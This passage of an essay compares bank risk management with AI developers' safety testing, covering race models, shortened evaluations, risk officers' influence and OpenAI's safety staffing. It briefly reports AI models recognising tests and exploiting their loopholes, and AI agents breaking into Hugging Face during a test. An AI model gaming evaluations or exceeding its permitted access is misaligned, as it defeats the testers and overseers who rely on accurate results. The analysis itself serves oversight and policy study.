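or complete safety if this figure is above 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity rises. It increases with μ, because when skill varies widely between teams, a team gains little by skimping on precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know more. The next table shows the results of their formulas for teams with full enmity (*e* = 1) and capabilities between 0 and 2.

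| What each team knows | Risk of disaster with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In this model, danger rises with the number of teams, as expected, but also, more oddly, with how much is known about the teams' capabilities. When every team's capability is public, the leader chooses its level of safety according to its lead over the runner-up. With full enmity and a lead of 0.5, it sets safety, *s*, at 0.5 and accepts a 50% chance of disaster. AI developers are closer to this case than to one where capabilities are unknown, because they publish test scores and can try one another's products.

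The model relies on the strong assumptions that there is one race with one winner and that precautions always slow a team down. It also fixes the value of success at 1 and disaster at 0, so the size of the prize has no effect. The model therefore gives a reason to worry about the number of competitors, which a boom can increase by funding more of them. It doesn't support the claim that a more lucrative market is more dangerous in itself, which rests on the trading model.

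### An experiment with rival players

Both models assume that competitors act rationally. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people actually do. They recruited participants online, paired them as rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step and an Unsafe choice one and a half. The Unsafe choice also earned more immediately, 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival chose Safe and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe.

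A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each extra round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and players who tied shared it. A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, with a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

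In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 each. If both always chose Unsafe, they could expect about 61 each in the 10 per cent group but only about 7 in the 90 per cent group. Even so, players in the 90 per cent group often chose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent were no more careful than those facing 60 per cent, and players' general attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices.

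The positive results are weaker evidence because they come from a search of the data afterwards. The clearest is that players responded to their rivals. In a level race, a player who had just chosen Safe had 1.8 to 1.9 times the odds of choosing Unsafe next if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The evidence is less firm for the result that the paper's title refers to, that players who fell behind took more risks. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The same estimates imply that a lead slightly increased those odds for a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival.

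This result supports one part of the trading model, that one competitor's haste spreads to another. It cannot show that competition causes carelessness, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group without one. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI accident could hurt many people outside the company.

### Shorter tests in 2024 and 2025

The first detailed public account of a rushed test at a frontier developer concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. According to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal, testers squeezed the evaluations for catastrophic risks into one week despite employees' complaints. Before the tests began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. Three people described the episode anonymously, and one said, "We basically failed at the process."

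OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners", though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the testing team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests but that this was not the best way to work. The team had anticipated the problem and rehearsed, with evaluators ready in several cities. It had also agreed with senior managers that if the tests revealed anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that had already passed. The team therefore still had a way to stop the new model, but it had little time to find problems that would justify doing so.

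OpenAI promised to allow more time in future. In April 2025, however, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving testers only days. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* repeats the report that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

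The six months of testing for GPT-4 may be a misleading baseline. GPT-4 was a large step beyond earlier models, and testers had to invent methods that they could later reuse. The drop from months to days therefore overstates the loss of care, though perhaps not by much if the staff who ran the later tests thought they were too short.

Dates for outside tests are firmer evidence than the memories of unnamed employees. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these dates from evaluators' reports and from system cards, which are developers' descriptions of a new model and its tests. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, had three weeks for GPT-5 in August 2025 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November. SecureBio, which assesses biological dangers, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

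These figures fall steadily, but three cases with two testers don't establish a trend, since a biological assessment may take less time. The time between a finding and a launch is more revealing. METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July and delivered preliminary results on 1 August. OpenAI released the model on 7 August, so it had six days to act on them. A serious problem would probably have taken longer to fix, and OpenAI would have had to postpone the launch or release the model without a fix.

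### Testing in 2026

By 2026 outside testers had better access, but they did not always get to check the final version. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 before its release in April. OpenAI then changed the safeguards to address a problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version. OpenAI replied that its own testing campaign with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious way to bypass its cybersecurity safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that this left the public relying on the company's word. The objection is fair, since another round of tests before the launch could have settled the question.

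Two months later, OpenAI gave METR much more access to GPT-5.6 Sol than ordinary customers get, including a version without the usual safeguards and the model's unedited written reasoning. But METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its published report that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve it. METR also found that its estimate of the model's ability on software tasks depended heavily on METR's own judgement calls.

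Other testers face the same difficulty as METR. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Testers would therefore learn less than before even if they had the same amount of time.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company said the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which tests whether it pursues its users' aims or harmful ones of its own, before employees could use it. OpenAI also described internal and external tests of attempts to defeat the model's safeguards. According to The Next Web (2026), OpenAI had delayed the release because of the model's hacking ability and then introduced it in stages. Reuters reported later that month that the company had shelved the successor, GPT-6.1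 Astra. These decisions are evidence against the view that developers in a boom always rush, though a delay after a test does not prove that the test was long enough.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were by then both expanding their work with outside evaluators, but it also describes doubts about the evaluators' independence and the quality of the science. OpenAI published its own terms for such work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay is normal practice for security flaws because early publication helps attackers, but it also means that customers may start using a model before they can read the assessors' findings.

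Safety documents are sometimes missing altogether. OpenAI issued a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but it did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, so readers could not tell what tests Pro had received.

Nearly all of these dates and disputes concern OpenAI, which was also the developer that most needed new money in late 2026. Concluding that the need for funding shortened the tests would require comparable figures for Anthropic and Google. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that its evaluators tried not to invite comparisons between companies. This may have helped persuade the companies to take part, but it deprives outsiders of the evidence that would best separate the effects of money from those of competition.

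### Where trading and AI differ

Unlike a trader who arrives too late and gets nothing, a developer that launches late still has a product to sell, as OpenAI did when it released GPT-6 Astra after a delay. How much revenue a delay loses depends on how long a model remains the developer's top model. METR published its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, and by 4 September GPT-6 Astra had replaced Sol at the top of OpenAI's range. If a model earned money evenly for those ten weeks and then stopped, a one-week delay would leave 90 per cent of its sales and a two-week delay 80 per cent. The two-week figure is below the 83 per cent threshold under which firms stop checking in the boom version of the trading example.

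The loss is probably smaller, because the older model continues to sell and the developer can also postpone the successor. Business customers who leave can come back. Launching first might matter more while a company is raising money or trying to win a long contract. On sales alone, however, a week or two of extra testing looks affordable, and the pressure is weaker than in the trading model.

Automation is another reason to be cautious about the evidence, because it can shorten a test without making it worse. In the trading model, a quicker check is an improvement because it is less likely to lose the trade. But automation helps only if checking speeds up more than the rest of the business, and developers are also using AI to build models faster. Automated tests are best at repeating questions that somebody has already thought of. Problems that appear only when a model works for weeks, or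 alongside many copies of itself, may still take weeks to find.

Bouvard and Lee also assume there are so many firms that none can affect the pace alone. But there are only a few frontier developers, so one that slowed down might noticeably relieve the pressure on the others, and they could agree on a minimum testing time. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argued that fear of American competition law discourages such agreements, because jointly delaying products can resemble a cartel restricting supply. OpenAI and Anthropic did test each other's models in a trial in 2025, so the fear does not prevent all cooperation. Felstead proposed that lawmakers or regulators state clearly which kinds of cooperation are legal.

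The pressure to be first may be greatest before the public launch. Developers use new models in their own research, and each model can help build the next. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used METR data to compare the models available to most Anthropic employees with those on sale between late February and late September 2026. The internal models led by about 5 points on average on an index of capability. A company can delay a launch for safety reasons while still benefiting from using the model internally, so a long wait before release does not necessarily mean that it has given up much.

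Tests just before a launch also come too late for dangers that arise during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of a July 2026 test in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Apollo wants outside evaluators to work inside AI developers with the same access as employees, though it has an interest in the matter because it evaluates models itself.

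annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggested regulating time instead of access, through a legal minimum wait before a company may use a new model internally for anything except safety tests. The wait would initially be 10 days and might rise to 90, counted from when the company gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model. This is close to the remedy that Bouvard and Lee proposed for banks, because a company could no longer gain those days by skipping its checks. Developers in other countries still could, so the rule would ease the race only among the companies it covered.

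## Pay, rank and growth targets: how risk officers lose influence

A compulsory wait before a company uses a new model would give testers time, but this helps only if somebody acts on what they find. Whether anyone does depends on how much influence risk officers have over the staff who bring in revenue. Risk officers can keep their titles and their formal right to refuse but still lose this influence, either because the revenue staff's rewards have grown or because the risk officers have begun to share in those rewards.

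### A trader and a risk manager

*Financial Risk Management* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2009) models a trader, who proposes buying one of two assets, and a risk manager, who approves or refuses the purchase. Each asset pays off in one of two equally likely states of the world and loses money in the other. The assets are worth the same on average, but the risky one has a larger gain and a larger loss. Before the trader chooses, both people see a signal of which state is coming, and it is right with probability *p* > 1/2.

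The trader earns a bonus only if the asset pays off. The bonus is *T* for the risky asset and *t* for the safe one, and because *T* is larger, the trader leans toward the risky asset. The manager also earns a reward if the asset pays off, *M* for the risky asset and *m* for the safe one. But each approval uses capital that another desk could have used, and the manager learns this cost only after hearing the proposal. The manager approves if the expected reward exceeds the cost.

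The interesting case is a warning, when the signal favours the safe asset. The trader heeds it if

*p* × A(*pm*) × *t* > (1 − *p*) × A((1 − *p*)*M*) × *T*

where A(*x*) is the chance that the manager approves when the expected reward is *x*. Each side multiplies the chance that the asset pays off, the chance of approval and the bonus. A proposal that defies the warning will probably earn the manager nothing, so the manager is likely to refuse it. The trader foresees this and proposes the safe asset. An effective risk manager may therefore seldom have to refuse anything, and a low number of refusals is not in itself a bad sign.

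If the chance of approval rises in proportion to the manager's expected reward, the condition becomes

(*T*/*t*) × (*M*/*m*) < [*p*/(1 − *p*)]².

If the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the right-hand side is about 5.4. A manager on flat pay (*M* = *m*) then keeps the trader honest until the risky asset pays the trader about 5.4 times as much as the safe one. If the manager's pay rises in the same ratio as the trader's, the limit falls to about 2.3, the square root of 5.4.

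A trader who needed no approval would also heed the warning up to 2.3 times, because 0.3 × 2.3 is about 0.7. So in this version of the model, a risk manager paid like a trader has no effect on the trader's choice.

Suppose the trader would earn 100 from the safe asset and 300 from the risky one, and a manager on flat pay approves the safe asset 70 per cent of the time and the risky one 30 per cent. After a warning, the trader can expect 0.7 × 0.7 × 100 = 49 from proposing the safe asset and 0.3 × 0.3 × 300 = 27 from proposing the risky one. If the manager's reward for the risky asset also triples, the chance of approval rises to 90 per cent, and the trader can expect 0.3 × 0.9 × 300 = 81 from ignoring the warning and proposing the risky asset.

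Whether the trader heeds a warning depends heavily on the quality of the signal. The next table gives the largest multiple of the safe bonus at which the trader still heeds one.

| How often the signal is right | No manager, or one whose pay rises with the trader's | Manager on flat pay |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 16 |

An independent manager helps much more when warnings are reliable than when they are vague. This is discouraging for AI developers because their test results are often ambiguous.

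In this model, a boom can cause the manager to lose control over traders without any change in the rules. Higher bonuses on risky business are enough to cause this, and so is greater optimism among traders about that business. Landier and colleagues also showed that control weakens if the risky asset becomes riskier while its average value stays the same, because the trader gains from the larger wins but does not bear the larger losses.

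### Prices and favours

One remedy in the model is to charge more for capital when a proposal goes against the signal. In the 70 per cent example, a surcharge that cuts the manager's approval of the risky asset from 30 to 20 per cent raises the trader's limit from 5.4 to about 8.2. A large enough surcharge always works, but banks usually take the price of risk from the market. In a boom, investors ask for little extra return on risky assets, so the surcharge shrinks while bonuses grow.

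Traders can also reward risk managers for approval, for example with a better-paid job on the trading desk. If the manager's flat reward equals the trader's bonus on the safe asset, allowing such offers lowers the limit from 5.4 to about 3.7. Traders who stand to gain more can offer more. This can matter even if nobody takes a bribe. *Governance, Risk Management, and Risk-Taking in Banks* (Stulz, 2014) points out that a risk manager with a completely separate reporting line may still hope to move into the business being monitored.

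Stulz also had doubts about making risk managers as independent as auditors. Auditors only verify results, but risk managers can block a profitable project or help a desk find a safer way to earn the same money. If colleagues treat risk managers as police, the risk managers may learn about new risks too late. The model leaves this problem out because its manager sees the signal without asking anyone.

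There is good evidence that pay changes how revenue staff behave. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied an experiment in which a bank moved some loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on lending volume. Their loan origination rate rose by 31 per cent and the default rate by 28 per cent. Stulz describes a study by Tobias Berg of another bank that rewarded loan officers for volume. There, defaults fell when risk managers monitored the decisions. Together, the studies support the main parts of the model, though loan officers make many small decisions and get much quicker feedback than someone approving a rare and dangerous one.

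The experiment is more convincing than a comparison of pay between firms. Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman (2010) argued that riskier financial firms may pay more because their managers want compensation for holding shares in a risky company. High pay and heavy risk-taking would then go together even if the pay caused none of the risk.

### UBS before the crisis

The Swiss bank UBS wrote down about $42.8 billion on American mortgages in 2007 and the first half of 2008, a bigger loss than most of its competitors had. The official account, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), is a public summary of a confidential investigation.

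UBS had publicly announced that it wanted its investment bank to overtake its direct competitors and become a market leader. The board set ambitious targets for profit and market position but kept a conservative attitude to risk. Some staff thought the targets conflicted with this caution. Others believed the existing limits left enough room for growth, and their view prevailed. The bond and mortgage business had fallen behind its rivals, partly because UBS had moved people and skills from it into a new in-house hedge fund. The managers of that business were under pressure to catch up.

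They did so largely with collateralized debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools mortgage securities and divides the income into slices of different rank. The top slices lose money only after the lower ones have been wiped out. Rating agencies gave the top slices their best rating, AAA. These slices paid little interest and were hard to sell, and by the end of the boom the CDO business could continue only because banks like UBS kept them. UBS held about $50 billion of them when the crisis began, and they accounted for about $21.7 billion of the write-downs.

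Cheap funding made this attractive. UBS could borrow on good terms because of its high credit rating, and it passed the money on to all its businesses at the same rate, regardless of the risk or how long they needed it. Suppose the top slices earned 0.2 percentage points more than this internal rate. A holding of $1 billion would bring in only $2 million a year, so a desk that wanted $100 million would need $50 billion. If the bank had added 0.3 points to the internal rate to reflect the risk, the $50 billion holding would have lost $50 million a year, and the desk would have had no reason to build it up. This is the surcharge in Landier and colleagues' model, and they cited UBS as a bank that failed to apply one.

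A cap on the size of the holdings would also have worked. Senior managers had discussed the rapid growth of the bank's balance sheet since 2005, but UBS set no hard limits until mid-2007. A risk committee rejected a request for them in March 2007, though it asked the treasurer to keep working on a better internal price.

UBS's existing controls barely detected the danger. Its main measure of market risk relied heavily on credit ratings, so the AAA slices added almost nothing to the measured risk. Risk reports left out positions that the bank considered hedged, although some of these hedges covered losses only up to 2 to 4 per cent of the position's value. If a $100 million holding with a 3 per cent hedge lost $40 million, UBS would bear $37 million of the loss, but the holding would not have appeared in the reports beforehand.

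Risk officers also approved many transactions one at a time and late. Under one procedure, they considered the hedges for the top slices only after the bank held the slices. A review of the whole business might have led to a ceiling on its size, but UBS was still preparing one when the market collapsed.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found no evidence that risk staff had recognized the danger and deliberately ignored it, or that managers had knowingly taken incalculable risks for a bonus. The staff who built up the positions trusted the bank's controls, and the people responsible for those controls trusted the ratings. This suggests that misplaced confidence did more damage than suppressed warnings.

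This finding calls for some caution because the commission relied heavily on UBS's own inquiry, and a bank would rather admit mistakes than misconduct. The commission had also supervised UBS, and it acknowledged that supervisors had failed to see the danger. But UBS added to its holdings in the second quarter of 2007 and had put part of its cash reserve into other AAA securities, on which it lost nearly $2 billion. This supports the finding, since people who expected a collapse would be unlikely to make those investments.

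UBS's risk function could block risks that it recognized. The bank repeatedly refused to raise limits or approve deals in its lending to heavily indebted companies, for example. But growth pressure seems to have weakened the effort to recognize new risks. Staff on the revenue side wanted quick, favorable decisions and regarded checks as tedious, and the commission thought that risk staff tended to carry out those checks as quickly and sparingly as possible.

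The bank already had some of the missing information. A research group published many signs that the mortgage market was getting worse, although even its analysts did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Internal auditors told a risk committee that the top slice of a CDO can lose its protection suddenly. The committee asked for a closer review of the investment bank's positions but received the results only after the crisis had begun. The model's solution of putting a manager on flat pay would not have helped much here, because the manager's independence matters only after someone has read the warning.

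### HBOS

The British bank HBOS dismissed Paul Moore, its head of regulatory risk, in 2005. In 2009, after HBOS had needed a rescue, he told a parliamentary committee that he had lost his job for warning the bank's leaders that they were growing too fast. His successor came from sales and had no background in risk management. HBOS denied Moore's allegation and pointed to an investigation by its auditor, KPMG, which had rejected his claims.

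Later official findings supported much of Moore's account of the bank. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the central risk function had lower status than the business divisions. Successive heads of risk had little experience in risk management and knew their best chances of promotion were elsewhere in the bank. Those career incentives resemble the side payments in the model, although they required no explicit offer. In 2015 Britain's financial regulators also blamed a strategy that put growth ahead of risk and a board that did not challenge it enough.

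These findings do not establish why HBOS dismissed Moore, or that the bank would have survived if it had listened to him. Moore complained mostly about how the bank sold products to ordinary customers, but its biggest losses came from lending to companies, much of it for property. A weak risk department can ignore the warnings it receives and also fail to produce the ones the bank most needs. The low rank of HBOS's risk officers probably did more harm than the bank's treatment of any one of them.

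### Pay and rank across many banks

Pay is a rough measure of rank. If the head of risk earns nearly as much as the other top executives, the firm presumably values the role and can attract someone those executives will take seriously. This is compatible with the case for flat pay, because a salary can be high without rising when a risky deal succeeds.

In *Financial regulation and securitization*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2009) studied American subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with poor credit records. Some loans were easier to sell on than others for reasons that had little to do with the borrower, and Keys and colleagues used this difference to measure how much less careful lenders became when they could pass on the risk. Lenders that paid their head of risk more relative to the other top executives had fewer defaults, but stronger risk departments only partly offset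 the carelessness.

Keys and colleagues also found that more heavily regulated lenders made worse loans. Lightly regulated lenders had more fragile finances, and they suggested that fear of failure kept these lenders careful. If so, easy money might weaken discipline by removing that fear.

The result on pay could mean that highly paid risk officers make banks safer, or that cautious banks pay them well. Stulz stressed the second possibility. A bank for which a large loss would be very damaging has good reason to keep its risk low, and it will probably hire a strong head of risk to help. A reckless bank that merely copied the salary might not become any safer. Stulz described another study, of the 60 largest listed banks between 2004 and 2010, in which banks with higher-ranking risk officers took less risk but did no better in the crisis. Other researchers have combined several such measures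 into an index of the strength of a bank's risk function.

On balance, the evidence suggests that risk officers' pay and rank are signs of how seriously a firm takes its risk function. There is much weaker evidence that raising one person's salary would make a firm safer.

### Computing power at OpenAI

Safety researchers at an AI developer need computing power as well as salaries, because they have to train and run models to study them. The same chips could train a new product or serve customers, so how the company allocates them shows how much priority it gives safety work relative to other uses.

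In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems more intelligent than people. The company promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, over four years. The team's leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher. Less than a year later, after both had resigned, OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people.

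In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that about six people familiar with the Superalignment team's work said it never received close to that amount. The team had a much smaller share of the regular computing budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely rejected its requests for extra chips between budgets. It did publish research, including an experiment in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

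None of the sources gave an exact share, and nobody had told the team how to calculate the promised 20 per cent. It could have meant 5 per cent in each of the four years, or 1 or 2 per cent at first and most of the total in the last year. Under the second reading, OpenAI could have kept the promise while giving the team very little in its first year. Unlike a bank's risk limit, the promise set no clear number that the team could cite.

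OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote that the commitment covered safety work across the company, but the original announcement introduced the number together with the new team. If the money for computing went to other safety projects, OpenAI's total safety effort may have been larger than the team's experience suggests, but the company has not published figures that would show whether it was.

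The sources also thought rank mattered. In November 2023 Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who soon returned, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five people said the shortage then got worse because the team had lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another source said the trouble started much earlier, and both accounts could be true. In either case, a team whose resources depend on one person's standing has little protection when that person falls out with the chief executive.

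Leike wrote on leaving that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that the company had to keep strengthening its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They emphasized testing the models then in development over theories about much more powerful ones. A company could reasonably prefer this, and part of the dispute was over which safety research was worth doing. But that preference would not explain why OpenAI had promised the computing power.

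### Reorganisations and resignations

By August 2024, about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left, according to Fortune (2024). Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman joined Anthropic, a rival developer.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reports that OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under one leader in July 2026, and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems for two years, was leaving. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

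This looks like a bank making its risk function report to the business it checks. If the same executive is responsible for research progress and for objections to it, the objections may never reach the chief executive. But the comparison is not exact, because researchers build models rather than sell them, and much safety work consists of changing how a model is trained. Stulz's point about information also applies, since safety staff who work closely with researchers will hear about problems earlier. At UBS, separate groups had noticed parts of the problem but did not combine what they knew in time.

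In September 2026, two months after the merger, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra following internal safety tests. This is evidence against the more pessimistic reading, because a safety function that reported to a research lead was at least able to contribute to a costly decision to hold back a model. One such decision is not enough to show that the arrangement will work every time, particularly as OpenAI had just been through a serious public incident, the break-in by its agents at Hugging Face, which would have made it easier to argue for caution.

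The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. They had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI said they had damaged "the trust essential to our work" by breaking its rules on access to sensitive information (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports*, 2026). The company did not say what they had shared or with whom.

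Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether this was ordinary discipline or suppression. Any AI developer has to protect some information, such as security flaws and the models themselves. But if the three had tried to report a danger their managers were ignoring, the case would be much closer to what Moore alleged at HBOS. Either way, the dismissals might make other staff more reluctant to talk to outside evaluators.

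David Robinson resigned two days later. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that the company rushed from one launch to the next with too little room for care, and he blamed its culture rather than a missing rule. In his view, AI developers needed the rigor of nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. There was no reported link between his resignation and the dismissals.

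Robinson objected mainly to learning by trial and error, in which OpenAI releases a model, looks for problems and improves its safeguards in response. In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. The best case for OpenAI's method is that it exposes problems while models are still weak enough for the mistakes to be tolerable. The disagreement is partly about when trial and error stops being sensible. Robinson argues that OpenAI is keeping the same habits as it moves from a situation where each error is small to one where a single error could be enormous.

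### Safety staff with shares

Many AI developers pay their staff partly in shares. At OpenAI, share-based pay for all employees, not only safety staff, equalled about a quarter of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A safety reviewer who holds shares therefore differs from the manager on flat pay in Landier and colleagues' model.

Suppose a reviewer's reward for a launch that goes ahead despite a warning and succeeds is 1.5 times the reward for a cautious launch. If the signal is right 70 per cent of the time, the reviewer's chance of approving the risky launch rises from 30 to 45 per cent. The revenue side then heeds the warning only if the risky launch pays it no more than 3.6 times as much as the safe one, down from 5.4 times.

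But shares can also lose value, and the model does not include this. If a failed launch would cost the reviewer 0.3 times the normal reward, the chance of approval falls to 24 per cent (0.3 × 1.5 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24), which makes the reviewer a little stricter than one on flat pay. The effect of shares on how careful safety staff are therefore depends on whether an accident would lower the share price and whether staff would still own the shares when it fell.

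Stulz cites his earlier research with Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, which found that banks whose top managers held larger stakes did worse in the crisis. Those managers had a strong reason to protect the value of their shares, but they misjudged the risk or thought it worth taking. Owning shares gives people a reason to avoid losses they can foresee, but does little to make them guard against tail risks they believe are negligible.

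Safety staff may face the most pressure before a listing. Employees of a private company usually cannot sell their shares freely, so much of their wealth can depend on the listing going well. When OpenAI lowered the valuation it was seeking in late 2026, someone with $4 million of shares at the higher figure would have lost about $430,000 on paper. A safety reviewer in that position who recommends delaying an important launch risks their own wealth and the goodwill of colleagues who also hold shares. Once the company has listed and any ban on early sales has ended, staff can sell and are under less pressure, but they can also cash in before a slow-moving problem comes to light.

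Shares also gave employees a reason not to criticize their employer. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticized the company or mentioned that the clause existed. It told them they would also lose the shares if they refused to sign. Altman said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, that the company had never taken back anyone's shares, and that it was correcting the documents. The threat could keep people quiet even if it was never carried out, and some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity because they feared losing their shares.

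### How much a resignation proves

Because of those agreements, the number of public complaints from before mid-2024 probably understates how many former employees had complaints. But departures and public criticism can also overstate safety problems. Skilled AI researchers receive generous offers during a boom, and some would leave even a company with excellent safety discipline. People who resign over a disagreement are also more likely to publish an essay about the company than satisfied employees who stay.

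The significance of OpenAI losing half its safety staff depends on how many of its other researchers left in the same period. If nearly half of them left too, the cause was probably the job market or general turmoil at the company, but if only a tenth did, something was wrong with the safety jobs in particular. OpenAI has not published the comparison.

Testimony from former employees is more useful when it includes checkable facts, such as the claim that Superalignment received far less than 20 per cent of the computing power, which several people made independently of Leike. Robinson's judgement of OpenAI's culture is harder to check, but it deserves some weight because he had worked on so many launches. Neither can show that the boom caused the problem, because university research groups can also lose disputes over equipment, and some of the trouble at OpenAI followed a struggle for control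 of the board.

Whatever the reason they leave, experienced people take with them knowledge of past failures and the standing to insist on a delay, and their replacements need time to acquire both.

A lack of protest from a safety team is also weak evidence that a developer is safe. Risk officers at UBS had no reason to resign in protest over the bank's $50 billion of mortgage securities, because they believed the securities were safe.

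## Long success and forgotten losses: how written standards loosen

Misplaced confidence, which did so much damage at UBS, may be a normal result of a long run without losses. Loan officers learn from bad loans which borrowers they misjudged, which contract terms protected the bank and which warning signs they missed. In *The institutional memory hypothesis and the procyclicality of bank lending behaviour*, Berger and Udell (2003) proposed that banks gradually lose this knowledge after each bad spell and lend more freely as a result.

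### How lending skills fade

Part of the loss comes from turnover. Officers who lived through the last bust leave or are promoted, and the bank hires more people to meet growing demand. Suppose a bank loses 15 per cent of its experienced officers a year while its total staff grows by 10 per cent a year. After five years, only about 28 per cent of its loan officers have ever dealt with a wave of bad loans. Those who remain also lose skill through disuse. They get worse at telling weak borrowers from sound ones and approve loans they would once have refused.

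The bank's checks on its officers weaken at the same time. Loan reviewers judge officers largely by how their past loans turned out. In good years few loans fail, so a careless officer's record looks much like a careful one's. Shareholders and regulators have the same difficulty judging the bank as a whole, with even less information.

Managers who suspect a decline can charge risky classes of borrower more, or reduce the amount an officer may lend without approval. But these measures also affect good customers and may drive them away. In an earlier version of the paper, Berger and Udell (2002) explained that managers might do nothing because a bank that tightened alone would report lower profits than similar banks in the short run. Managers may do better to let officers lend freely and find out in the next bust which officers were competent.

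### Two decades of American bank lending

Berger and Udell tested the hypothesis on American banks between 1980 and 2000, roughly two business cycles. For each bank and year, they measured the time since the bank's allowance for loan losses had peaked as a share of total loans, looking back up to ten years. They then tested whether lending grew faster as this time lengthened, controlling for the bank's financial health, size, local competition and loan demand. In the strictest version, they also removed everything that affected all banks in the same year, so that the general business cycle could not produce the result.

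Lending to businesses grew about 0.53 percentage points faster for each additional year since the worst losses. After five years, that comes to 2.65 points, which is large compared with average growth of 6.52 per cent. The effect appeared in both decades and at banks of every size.

Faster lending is only indirect evidence of lower standards, because a bank might have found more good borrowers. Interest rates provide a little more evidence. After five good years, the smallest banks charged business borrowers about a quarter of a percentage point less, as one would expect if their loan officers were mistaking risky borrowers for safe ones. Large banks did not lower their rates.

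The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, asks senior managers at about 60 large banks every quarter whether they have changed their lending standards. From 1990 to 2000 the managers reported no change about 85 per cent of the time, and they reported tightening more often than easing. They did not become more likely to report easing as the years passed since their bank's last losses, even though lending at large banks sped up. Perhaps standards slipped without the managers intending it, or the managers were trying to offset the slippage. They may also have been reluctant to admit easing to a body that supervises banks. In any of these cases, a researcher who relied on the banks' official standards would have missed the change.

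Berger and Udell did not observe how many of a bank's officers had lived through a bust, or how skilled the officers were. A bank's owners might also take several years to become willing to take risks again, which would produce the same pattern with no loss of skill. The data are good evidence that lending speeds up as time passes since the last bad losses, but weaker evidence that forgetting is the reason.

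### Mortgage lenders in fast-growing markets

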